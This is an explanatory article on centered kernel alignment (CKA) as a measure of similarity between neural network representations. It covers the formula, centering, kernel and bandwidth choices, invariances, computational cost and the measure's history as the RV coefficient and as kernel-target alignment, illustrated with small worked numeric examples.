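# Centered kernel alignment as a measure of similarity between neural networks

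## What problem is centered kernel alignment meant to solve?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two neural network layers are by comparing their responses to the same inputs. In its standard form, it gives a single number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same arrangement of the inputs, up to rotation and overall size). The layers can be in the same network or in different ones, and they can have different numbers of units. Kernel alignment already had other uses in machine learning when *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed the centered version for comparing trained networks.

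Such a number is needed because a network's outputs reveal only part of what happens inside it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the values computed along the way. They point out that two networks can be similar in the first sense but not the second. In an early experiment, described in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points, or seeds. The classifiers' accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. With accuracies this close, the four networks could have learned the same internal representations or different ones.

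### A layer's activations as a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of many units, or neurons. For each input, every unit outputs a number called its activation, so a layer of 512 units turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers. Stacking the lists for n photographs gives a matrix with n rows and p columns, where p is the number of units. This matrix is the layer's representation of those n examples, and each column is a feature. (If a layer outputs a grid of values for each image, the grid must first be flattened into one row.) Throughout, X is the n × p1 matrix for one layer and Y is the n × p2 matrix for the other. The widths p1 and p2 can differ, but both matrices must use the same examples in the same order.

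Each row of the matrix holds the whole layer's response to one example, which makes the example a point in a space with one axis per unit. Each column holds one unit's responses to all the examples. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used this column as their working definition of what a unit represents, since nobody can record the unit's response to every possible input. A representation defined this way describes a layer only on the chosen examples.

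An invented case with four pictures and two tiny layers will serve for the rest of this section:

| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Poodle | 4 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Van | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 of layer A clearly responds to dogs. It is harder to say what the columns of layer B represent, and at first the two layers seem mostly unrelated.

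### Why units cannot be paired off

Two neural networks can't be compared by matching units with the same number, such as unit 7 in each, because the numbering is arbitrary. As Li and colleagues note, shuffling the units within a layer, and their outgoing connections to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. Networks trained from different seeds also start from different random weights, so nothing ties a position in one to the same position in the other.

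Units in one network cannot always be paired one to one with units in another. Li and colleagues correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, over the ImageNet validation images, and picked the best match for each. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from close to 1 for the best-matched units to about 0.3 for the worst, and the later layers also had units with no real match. One explanation they offer is that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where the other uses five. One-to-one pairing would then leave the sixth unit with a poor match, although both networks may carry the same information about faces.

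The results in *Convergent Learning* were compatible with networks sharing a core set of units. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) later used a stricter test, searching two networks for small sets of units that could reproduce each other's activations to within a tolerance. It found almost none, even in layers close to the input or the output. The two findings probably differ partly because a fairly high correlation is easier to reach than mutual reconstruction.

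Units also can't be paired one-to-one between layers of different widths. In the networks that Li and colleagues trained, for example, the first layer has 96 channels and the sixth has 4,096 units.

Information is also spread across units. Raghu and colleagues studied a 512-unit layer from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Keeping 25 well-chosen directions, each a weighted mixture of units, gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512 units. Keeping 100 individual units gave lower accuracy than keeping the best 20 directions. They concluded that each of those directions draws on five or more units on average. A method that examines units one at a time would miss most of this structure.

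### What researchers wanted to know

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random seeds, which layers correspond across different architectures, and how much the representations change when the training data change.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network on a narrower task, has since raised a fourth question: which layers does it change, and by how much? Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used CKA to compare each layer of OLMo2-32B, an open language model, before and after it was trained to follow instructions. CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. This gave them a number for each layer that showed where the model had changed, without having to match individual units.

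### Comparing examples instead of units

Centered kernel alignment avoids having to match units between networks. It measures how similar each pair of examples is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. For n examples, both tables are n × n regardless of the layers' widths, and their rows and columns represent the same examples, so they can be compared directly.

Neuroscientists had reached this idea earlier while working on a harder version of the problem, since a monkey's neurons have no known counterparts in a human brain or a computer model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe how researchers can compare brain regions, species and models without mapping one set of neurons onto another. For each system, researchers tabulate the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli, then compare the tables. Similarly, two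 maps of one country may differ in orientation and scale, but the distances between towns on one map are proportional to those on the other.

CKA's version of the chart measures the similarity of two examples with the **dot product**, which multiplies their activations unit by unit and adds up the results. It is large when both examples strongly activate the same units. In layer A, the beagle and the poodle score 4×4 + 1×3 = 19, while the beagle and the truck score 4×0 + 1×1 = 1. The n × n table of these scores is the **Gram matrix**, written K = XXᵀ for the first layer and L for the second.

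Raw dot products have a defect. In layer A the van scores 9 with itself and also 9 with the poodle, because unit 2 is active to some degree for every picture and that constant background inflates the scores. **Centering** removes it: subtract from each feature its mean over the examples, so that an activation counts as above or below average. In layer A both means are 2, and the beagle's (4, 1) becomes (2, −1). The same operation can act directly on the Gram matrix, as HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centering matrix; its effect is to subtract the row and column means. For layer A the centered table is:

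| | Beagle | Poodle | Truck | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Poodle | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Truck | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Van | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The table now groups dogs with dogs and vehicles with vehicles. The same calculation for layer B's three columns gives the same table with every entry multiplied by nine. CKA divides out the overall size of the two tables, so it gives the two layers a score of exactly 1. Matching individual units would have missed this similarity, because the second unit of layer A has a correlation of at most 0.71 with any unit of layer B.

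The points form a cloud of the same shape in both layers, and two more terms describe that shape. The **variance** of a feature is how widely its values spread around their mean. A **principal component** is a direction through the cloud, ranked by the variance along it. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, the first principal component runs along its length and the second runs across its thickest part. In layer A, the first component separates dogs from vehicles and accounts for 80% of the variance. Layer B's first component does the same, but it runs diagonally across all three units.

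Real networks show a similar but less exact pattern. Kornblith and colleagues compared an intermediate layer from two networks with the same design but different random seeds, and found that the CIFAR-10 test images fell in similar places along the first two principal components of each. Comparing the shapes of the clouds would be little use without some such regularity.

The dot product is one choice of **kernel**, a function that scores the similarity of two examples. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, whose score is 1 for two examples at the same point and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A width setting controls how fast it falls. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the two kernels in most experiments and used the dot product by default. Most later work also uses the dot product, and CKA with this kernel is called linear CKA.

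Layer B matches layer A perfectly because it was made by rotating layer A's cloud of points into three dimensions, tripling its size, and adding a constant to each unit. None of these steps changes the linear CKA score. An **invariance** of a similarity index is a change to the activations that leaves the score the same. Reordering the units is also an invariance. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the Gram matrix as a sum of one small table per unit, so reordering the units only reorders the terms and leaves the sum unchanged.

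Stretching the cloud in one direction, however, can change which inputs are close together. Multiplying the activations of unit 2 in layer A by ten moves the truck and the van, which were neighbours, far apart. This changes the linear CKA score but not the scores from measures based on canonical correlation analysis, which were CKA's main rivals in 2019.

Deciding which changes an index should ignore requires a judgement about what "the same representation" means, and that judgement can vary with the case. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these representations destroys the meaning of the axes, so an index that ignores rotation would be unsuitable.

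### Reading a CKA heat map

Researchers usually compute CKA for every pair of layers and show the results as a CKA heat map, a grid of coloured cells. Both axes list layers in order from input to output, and each cell's colour shows the CKA between its two layers. Brighter cells usually indicate greater similarity, but a colour scale that starts at 0.9 can make small differences look large.

A map of one network against itself is symmetric, with a diagonal of ones where each layer is compared with itself. If the colour fades quickly away from the diagonal, each layer changes the representation a good deal, while a wide bright area means that many layers in a row change it little. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, describe two patterns in residual networks (ResNets), image networks in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input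 past the next few layers and add it back in. One is a fine checkerboard, which comes from this design because the layers just after each shortcut rejoins resemble one another more than they resemble the layers in between. The other is a large bright square covering many consecutive layers, which they named the block structure and which appears as networks become wider or deeper. Their maps have many more rows than the network's stated depth because every intermediate step counts as a layer.

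A similarity map of two different networks doesn't necessarily have a diagonal of ones. If the networks share a design, a bright diagonal means that layers at the same depth correspond. If their designs differ, the bright region can bend, and its path shows which layers correspond. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, an image network that can combine information from distant parts of a picture even in its first layer. The lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half matched about the next third. The transformer's last layers didn't closely resemble any in the ResNet. The ResNet therefore needed many more layers to reach representations like those in the transformer's early layers. Comparing only layers at equal relative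 depth would have obscured this difference.

CKA remains in wide use, but since 2024 researchers have examined its statistical properties more closely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call it a dominant tool for comparing deep networks but show that its raw scores rise with layer width even for unrelated representations. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no formula applied to a limited sample can be right on average in every case.

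## How does CKA turn two sets of activations into one number?

The dog and vehicle pictures in the last section gave a CKA of exactly 1 because one layer's centered table was nine times the other's. The tables of trained layers are rarely exact multiples of each other. They agree about some pairs of examples and disagree about others, so CKA needs a rule for scoring partial agreement.

Three small representations, each with four examples and two units, are enough to work through the rule. Every column already has a mean of zero, so centering would change nothing.

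| Example | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 | Z, unit 1 | Z, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

In X, a strong unit separates examples 1 and 2 from examples 3 and 4, and a weak unit separates odd-numbered examples from even-numbered ones. Y has the same strong unit, but its weak unit separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. Z has the same two patterns as Y with their strengths swapped. X therefore shares only its strong pattern with Y and Z, and that pattern is strong in Y but weak in Z.

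### Two ways to do the same sum

A simple way to measure how far two tables agree is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. A pair of examples that scores high in both tables adds a large positive amount, and a pair that scores high in one and negative in the other subtracts. Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity that gives this sum in three forms:

⟨vec(XXᵀ), vec(YYᵀ)⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

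On the left, vec writes a matrix as one long list of numbers, and the angle brackets are the dot product of the two lists. In the middle, tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. On the right, the double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX.

We can compute the left side from one row of each table, because every row contributes the same amount in these examples. The first row of XXᵀ is 10, 8, −8, −10, and the first row of YYᵀ is 10, 8, −10, −8. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 100 + 64 + 80 + 80 = 324, or 1,296 over four rows. The first row of ZZᵀ is 10, −8, −10, 8. The same calculation with XXᵀ and ZZᵀ gives 100 − 64 + 80 − 80 = 36, or 144 over four rows.

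The right side gives the same totals without comparing any examples. YᵀX is a 2 × 2 table with a row for each unit of Y and a column for each unit of X, and each entry is the dot product of those two units' activations. The entry for the two strong units is 36 and the other three are 0, so the squared entries sum to 36² = 1,296. With Z in place of Y, the only nonzero entry is 12, so the sum is 12² = 144.

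Verma works through the algebra in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*. The squared norm of any matrix A is tr(AᵀA), so ‖YᵀX‖² = tr(XᵀYYᵀX). Moving the last factor to the front doesn't change the trace, so this equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). Since the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ are symmetric, the trace of their product is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

The left side of the equation compares how the two layers arrange the examples. On the right, each dot product is a covariance multiplied by n − 1, because the columns are centered. The right side is therefore (n − 1)² times the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other.

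### From HSIC to a score between 0 and 1

For general kernels the sum is written with the centering built in, and divided by (n − 1)²:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

This is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) as a measure of dependence between two sets of variables. Centering twice has the same effect as centering once (HH = H), so tr(KHLH) equals the trace of the product of the two fully centered tables, even though the formula applies H only to the two sides of L. In the example, n − 1 is 3, so HSIC is 1,296/9 = 144 for X and Y and 144/9 = 16 for X and Z.

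These values are hard to interpret alone because they depend on the units of measurement. Doubling every activation in X multiplies K by four, and HSIC with it, although the arrangement of the examples hasn't changed. CKA corrects for this by dividing by the geometric mean of each representation's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. For centered X and Y and the dot-product kernel, what remains is the form that most code uses:

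linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) = √1,312. YᵀY and ZᵀZ have the same norm, so CKA(X, Y) = 1,296/1,312 ≈ 0.99 and CKA(X, Z) = 144/1,312 ≈ 0.11.

The normalized formula is also the cosine of an angle. The n² entries of each centered Gram matrix (sixteen here) form a vector, and the formula divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. The angle is 9.0° for X and Y and 83.7° for X and Z. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, define the measure this way. They also show that, unlike cosines in general, it can't be negative, because the numerator is a sum of squares. Linear CKA is therefore 0 only when every unit of one layer is uncorrelated with every unit of the other, and 1 only when the two centered Gram matrices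 are proportional.

Cortes and colleagues use a small example to show why centering is needed. Half of the points are at one position with the label −1, and the other half are at another position with the label +1. The positions determine the labels, so a kernel on the positions should align perfectly with a kernel on the labels. But if the position kernel is the dot product plus 1, the uncentered cosine is only 0.71, because the added constant contributes to every pair. Centering removes the constant, which brings the cosine to 1.

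### The same score from principal components

A third form of linear CKA shows how much each direction in the data contributes. It uses the eigenvectors of the centered Gram matrix. The eigenvector uˣᵢ is a list of n numbers with length 1, and it gives the positions of the n examples along the i-th principal component of X, apart from scale. Its eigenvalue λˣᵢ is the variance along that component multiplied by n − 1. With K written as the sum of λˣᵢ uˣᵢ(uˣᵢ)ᵀ and L written likewise, the formula becomes:

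CKA = ΣᵢΣⱼ λˣᵢ λʸⱼ ⟨uˣᵢ, uʸⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ(λˣᵢ)² · √Σⱼ(λʸⱼ)²)

Every component of X meets every component of Y. The squared dot product measures how closely their patterns over the examples match, from 0 to 1, and the product of the two eigenvalues sets how much that match counts. In the example there are only three patterns, and any two different patterns have a dot product of zero, so a small table of eigenvalues holds everything the formula needs:

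| Pattern over the four examples | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | 0 | 4 | 36 |

X and Y share the first pattern, which contributes 36 × 36 = 1,296. X and Z also share this pattern, but it contributes only 36 × 4 = 144.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives these two cases the same score. Kornblith and colleagues show that its mean squared correlation is CKA's numerator without the eigenvalues, divided by the number of components in the smaller representation. X shares one of its two directions with Y and one with Z, so both pairs score 0.5. Y and Z contain the same two patterns, so their CCA score is the maximum of 1, but their CKA is 288/1312 ≈ 0.22.

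Because CKA multiplies eigenvalues together, strong components count for more than their share of the variance. The second component of X carries 10% of X's variance, but even when X is compared with itself, that component contributes only 16 of the 1,312 in the numerator, or 1.2%.

### Which changes leave the score alone

Rotating or reflecting a representation means replacing X with XU, where U is an orthogonal matrix (UUᵀ = I). The new Gram matrix is XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, the same as the old one. CKA depends on X only through the Gram matrix, so the score doesn't change. Reordering the units is a special case, because the matrix that reorders the columns of X is orthogonal.

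Multiplying the whole representation by a number α turns K into α²K. This multiplies both the numerator of CKA and the √HSIC(K, K) in its denominator by α², so the two factors cancel.

Because CKA is invariant to rotation, reordering the features doesn't change it. Flattening a convolutional layer's grid of values turns each position into a separate set of features, so scrambling the positions in the same way for every image only reorders the features. The scrambled layer therefore has a CKA of 1 with the original. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with handwritten digits and proposes a measure that takes position into account.

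Rescaling individual features does change the score. If D is a diagonal matrix with a separate factor for each unit, replacing X with XD gives the Gram matrix XD²Xᵀ. This is a sum of one table per unit, each multiplied by the square of that unit's factor. The normalization cancels only a factor shared by all the tables, so these separate factors remain. For example, Z is Y with the first unit divided by three and the second multiplied by three, which lowers the CKA with X from 0.99 to 0.11.

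*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicated features have a similar effect. Nine identical copies of a unit contribute as much as one unit with three times the activation. If Y had nine copies of its weak unit, its CKA with X would fall from 0.99 to 0.70, although the copies add no information.

Sensitivity to feature scale can also be useful. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformer networks to translate English into German, each from a different seed. They used each index to match layers in one network to the corresponding layers in another. One step inside each layer multiplies every feature by its own factor. With linear CKA, they matched layers correctly 78.6% of the time using activations from before this step and 95.6% using those from after it. With mean squared CCA, accuracy was 87.8% in both cases, because CCA is invariant to the step. The networks therefore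 shared some information in their feature scales.

### Choosing a kernel and a bandwidth

The RBF kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, has the formula:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel's width setting, σ, is called the bandwidth. Williams (2025) explains in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* that the kernel in effect replaces the distance between two examples with one that levels off. Beyond a certain distance, all pairs count as about equally far apart. A small σ makes the levelling off start at short distances, so only an example's nearest neighbours matter, while a large σ lets differences between long distances count too.

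No fixed value of σ suits every layer, because some layers have much larger activations than others. Kornblith and colleagues therefore set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples in each representation. If all the activations double, the median distance and σ double too, so the kernel values stay the same. Rotating the activations doesn't change the distances, so RBF CKA, like linear CKA, is invariant to both rotation and uniform scaling.

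The median distance in X is 6, and so it is in Y and Z. The table gives their RBF CKA at four bandwidths:

| Bandwidth, as a fraction of the median distance | CKA(X, Y) | CKA(X, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Linear kernel | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The 0.91 in the top row is mostly an artefact of the small bandwidth. At that bandwidth, the closest pairs in X score 0.25 and all other pairs score almost zero, while each example scores 1 with itself. Both Gram matrices are therefore close to the identity matrix. As σ shrinks towards zero, this happens to any two representations whose examples are all distinct, and their CKA approaches 1 whatever the networks have learned. Four widely spaced examples exaggerate the effect, but a high RBF score at a very small bandwidth always needs checking for it.

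At the other end of the table, the RBF scores converge to the linear ones. Alvarez proves that this always happens in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. When σ is large, the exponent is small. Since e^(−u) is approximately 1 − u for small u, each kernel value is roughly 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ². Centering removes the constant 1. The squared distance expands to ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ, and centering also removes the first two terms, because one depends only on the row of the table of kernel values and the other only on the column. That leaves the centered dot products divided by σ², and CKA's normalization cancels the σ².

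The gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². In the table, raising the bandwidth from 1 to 4 cuts the gap for X and Z from 0.033 to 0.002, close to the predicted sixteenfold drop. The proof depends on centering, and Alvarez gives a two-example case where the uncentered version never converges.

How large the bandwidth σ must be for RBF CKA to approach linear CKA depends on the data. Alvarez shows that the gap between the two scores is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², where σ is measured in units of the median distance between examples and ρ, the eccentricity, is the largest distance divided by the median. To test the bound, Alvarez trained small networks on twelve data sets, with 50 runs for each network width, and compared two hidden layers at bandwidths from 1/16 to 256. The scores differed clearly almost only when σ was below ρ. At small bandwidths, the RBF score for one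 data set of DNA sequences differed from the linear score by more than 70%, while most of the regression data sets showed little difference at any bandwidth. Some of the large differences may come from the RBF score's drift towards 1 rather than from nonlinear structure that the linear kernel misses.

Outliers raise ρ, which widens the range of bandwidths where the kernel matters. One of Alvarez's data sets, with eight unusual examples among about 2,000, had a ρ between 14 and 26. In wide layers, ρ tends to fall towards 1 because distances become more alike in high-dimensional spaces. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, later traced the result to the kernel's geometry. At large bandwidths, the distances between examples that the RBF kernel implies become proportional to the ordinary distances. Other methods that use those distances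 should therefore also approach their linear versions, and Alvarez proves this for principal component analysis.

The choice of kernel often makes little difference. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 data sets and found similar trends with the linear kernel and with an RBF kernel at a bandwidth of 0.2. But the choice did matter in some of Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching tests. For a small image network, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while RBF CKA found it 80.6% of the time at a bandwidth of 0.2, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. For the translation networks, with activations taken at the end of each layer, RBF CKA at a bandwidth of 0.4 found the right layer 98.1% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. The linear kernel is a reasonable default because it has no bandwidth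 to tune, but a surprising result is worth repeating with an RBF kernel at two or three bandwidths.

### The cost of computing it

The two sides of the opening identity give the same answer but take different amounts of computation. Comparing examples means building two n × n tables, which takes about n²(p1 + p2) multiplications. Comparing features means building YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, which takes about n(p1p2 + p1² + p2²). Comparing features takes less computation when the layers have fewer units than there are examples.

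For two layers of 512 units and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while each feature table has about 262,000. Using feature tables also takes about a thirteenth as many multiplications. For flattened convolutional layers, the Gram matrix can be the better choice. A 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels has 65,536 features, so its feature table would have 4.3 billion entries. Neither method requires finding eigenvectors, so the third form of CKA is mainly useful for interpreting a score.

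RBF CKA has no such shortcut. Its kernel corresponds to a dot product between infinitely long lists of features, so computing it exactly requires the n × n table, whose size grows with the square of the number of examples. One remedy is to use fewer examples. Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied subset of 10,000 images gave an accurate estimate of linear CKA on a data set the size of ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues split the data into batches of 256, averaged the HSIC terms over the batches and then took the ratio, which avoids holding every activation in memory. They used a debiased estimate of HSIC because the standard one depends on batch size.

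### Turning the score into a distance

The quantity 1 − CKA is zero for a perfect match and the same in both directions, but it is not a distance in the mathematical sense because it can violate the triangle inequality. That inequality requires the direct route from X to Z to be no longer than the route through Y. In the example, 1 − CKA is 0.89 from X to Z, while the route through Y adds up to only 0.79 (0.01 from X to Y and 0.78 from Y to Z).

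Williams and colleagues show that taking the arccosine of CKA solves the problem. The arccosine is the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, and angles obey the triangle inequality. X and Y are 9.0° apart, Y and Z are 77.3° apart, and X and Z are 83.7° apart, which is less than 86.3°, the sum of the other two angles.

A heat map keeps the same ordering after the conversion, because a higher CKA always means a smaller angle. The conversion matters for methods that combine distances, such as clustering, where two items close to a third should also be close to each other. Williams and colleagues tested a related score based on regularized CCA and found violations of this property in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and in about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image networks. They expected the most problems in large collections of very similar representations, because the arccosine curve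 bends most sharply near a score of 1.

Angles also let us describe a network as a path. After normalization, every centered Gram matrix has length 1, so all representations of the same examples lie on the surface of a sphere, and the arccosine of CKA is the distance along that surface between two representations. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, used this to trace a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from its input pixels to the correct labels. Unlike a table of raw CKA scores, the path let them measure how far each block of layers moved the representation and how directly it moved towards the labels.

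## Where did the formula come from, and which older measures does it equal?

Linear CKA is much older than its use on neural networks. Statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient, and psychologists were using a closely related one by about 1950. Machine learning researchers arrived at it in the 2000s through work on choosing kernels and on testing whether variables are related. Josse and Holmes (2016), in *Measuring multivariate association and beyond*, studied citations and found that each discipline mostly uses its own coefficient, with few citations between disciplines. This separation largely explains why one quantity has so many names.

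### Comparing factors, then whole tables

The psychologists needed to tell whether two studies had found the same factor. A factor analysis takes many people's scores on many tests and explains them by a few underlying factors, such as verbal ability. Each factor has a list of loadings, which show how strongly each test depends on it. Two studies of different people produce two lists of loadings, which may or may not describe the same factor. Tucker (1950) reviewed the literature for the United States Army in *Synthesis of Factor Analysis Studies*, and one of the literature's two main strands was a controversy over whether factors stay the same from study to study.

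Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two lists of factor loadings. The source usually cited for it is Tucker's 1951 report, *A Method for Synthesis of Factor Analysis Studies*. Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*, credits the psychologist Cyril Burt with first defining it, as the "unadjusted correlation", and Tucker with giving it its present name.

The congruence coefficient only works if each entry in one list has a known partner in the other. Abdi gives an example in which two experts each rate six wines on three scales. The entry-by-entry cosine between the two centered tables of ratings is 0.74. Swapping the second expert's first two columns lowers it to −0.15, although the ratings hold the same information. This problem is especially serious for neural networks because the order of their units is arbitrary.

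The RV coefficient avoids the problem by comparing the wines instead of the scales. The French statistician Yves Escoufier introduced it in the early 1970s as a version of the correlation r for vectors, which is how it got its name. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, treat each data table as a configuration of n points, one per individual, and use RV to measure how similar two configurations are. RV has the same formula as linear CKA, the cosine between two centered Gram matrices. The wine ratings have an RV of 0.79, regardless of column order.

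Kornblith and colleagues list both RV and Tucker's coefficient as equivalents of linear CKA. This is exactly right for RV, but Abdi notes that Tucker's formula agrees only for tables such as Gram matrices, whose entries are dot products. CKA is therefore Tucker's cosine applied to Gram matrices rather than to loadings. Tucker's original coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, while CKA can't go below 0.

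Josse and Holmes note that when each table has a single column, RV is the square of the ordinary correlation. A correlation of 0.5 then gives an RV of only 0.25, so a moderate CKA score can reflect a fairly strong relationship.

Robert and Escoufier also showed that principal component analysis, regression, canonical correlation analysis and several other classical methods can all be seen as searching for the transformation of the data that maximizes RV, each under its own constraints. Escoufier (1977) then argued that an n × n table of distances between subjects, together with a weight for each subject, characterizes a data analysis, so comparing two analyses means comparing their tables. Most users of RV have been in ecology and food science, where researchers might check whether tasters' descriptions of a set of yogurts agree with the chemical measurements.

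### Choosing a kernel for a classifier

A kernel classifier sees its data only through the similarities that the kernel assigns, so a badly chosen kernel limits what it can learn. In 2001 Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed a way to judge a kernel before training anything. Suppose that every example has a label y of +1 or −1. The ideal kernel would score each pair of examples as the product of their labels, which is +1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two of different classes. The alignment of a real kernel is the cosine between its Gram matrix K and this ideal table:

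A = ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ / (n‖K‖)

The numerator is the same entry-by-entry sum as in CKA, and the n in the denominator is the length of the ideal table, because its n² entries all have size 1. The formula is CKA without the centering and with labels in place of a second representation.

An alignment measured on training data would be of little use if a fresh sample gave a very different value, so Cristianini and colleagues set out to prove that the sample value stays close to its expected value. They also tested whether improvements carry over to new data. They split a Gram matrix into its eigenvectors and gave more weight to those that agreed with the known labels. On a set of breast cancer records with half the labels known, this raised the alignment from 0.075 to 0.242 on the labelled half and from 0.084 to 0.181 on the other half. With only a fifth of the labels known, the gain on the labelled part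 was larger, but alignment on the rest fell from 0.081 to 0.034 because the method had overfitted the few labels it was given.

### What centering repaired

Cortes and colleagues found that the uncentered score also depends on the sizes of the classes, which is a worse problem. In the two-position example from the last section, if a fraction α of the points belong to one class, the uncentered alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²). This rises from 0.71 for an even split to 0.91 for a 90:10 split, even though the kernel and the difficulty of the task stay the same. The score rises because very unequal classes make most entries of the ideal table positive, and the constant in the kernel shifts the kernel's entries in the same direction. With centering, the alignment is 1 for any split.

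The effect can be serious on real data. Cortes and colleagues measured how well alignment correlated with accuracy across a range of kernels on five data sets. On four of them, both centered and uncentered alignment had correlations of 0.86 or more. On the fifth, a classification task called splice, the correlation was 0.95 for centered alignment but −0.45 for uncentered alignment, so choosing kernels by uncentered alignment would have tended to favor the less accurate ones.

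There are two ways to center a Gram matrix, which is a table of similarities. CKA makes every row and every column sum to zero. The other method subtracts the overall mean from every entry, as an ordinary correlation between two tables would, so only the grand total becomes zero. Cortes and colleagues rejected the second method because it has no direct bearing on how well a linear predictor can use the features.

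Their main purpose was to combine several kernels into one. They had introduced the centered measure for this in an earlier conference paper, *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms*. The better of their two-stage methods chooses all the weights together to maximize the combined kernel's alignment with the labels. It consistently beat equal weighting, which earlier methods had struggled to do. They also proved that the gap between the sample alignment and its true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that a kernel with high centered alignment always allows a good predictor. According to Cortes and colleagues, the earlier proofs of the second result, for uncentered alignment in classification, were wrong.

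### Testing whether two variables are independent

HSIC, the numerator of CKA, began as a test of whether two variables have any relationship. Ordinary correlation misses some relationships. Suppose a unit in one layer takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three examples, and a unit in another layer takes the squares of those values, 1, 0 and 1. The first unit completely determines the second, but their correlation and linear CKA are both zero, because the second unit's fall from 1 to 0 cancels its rise back to 1.

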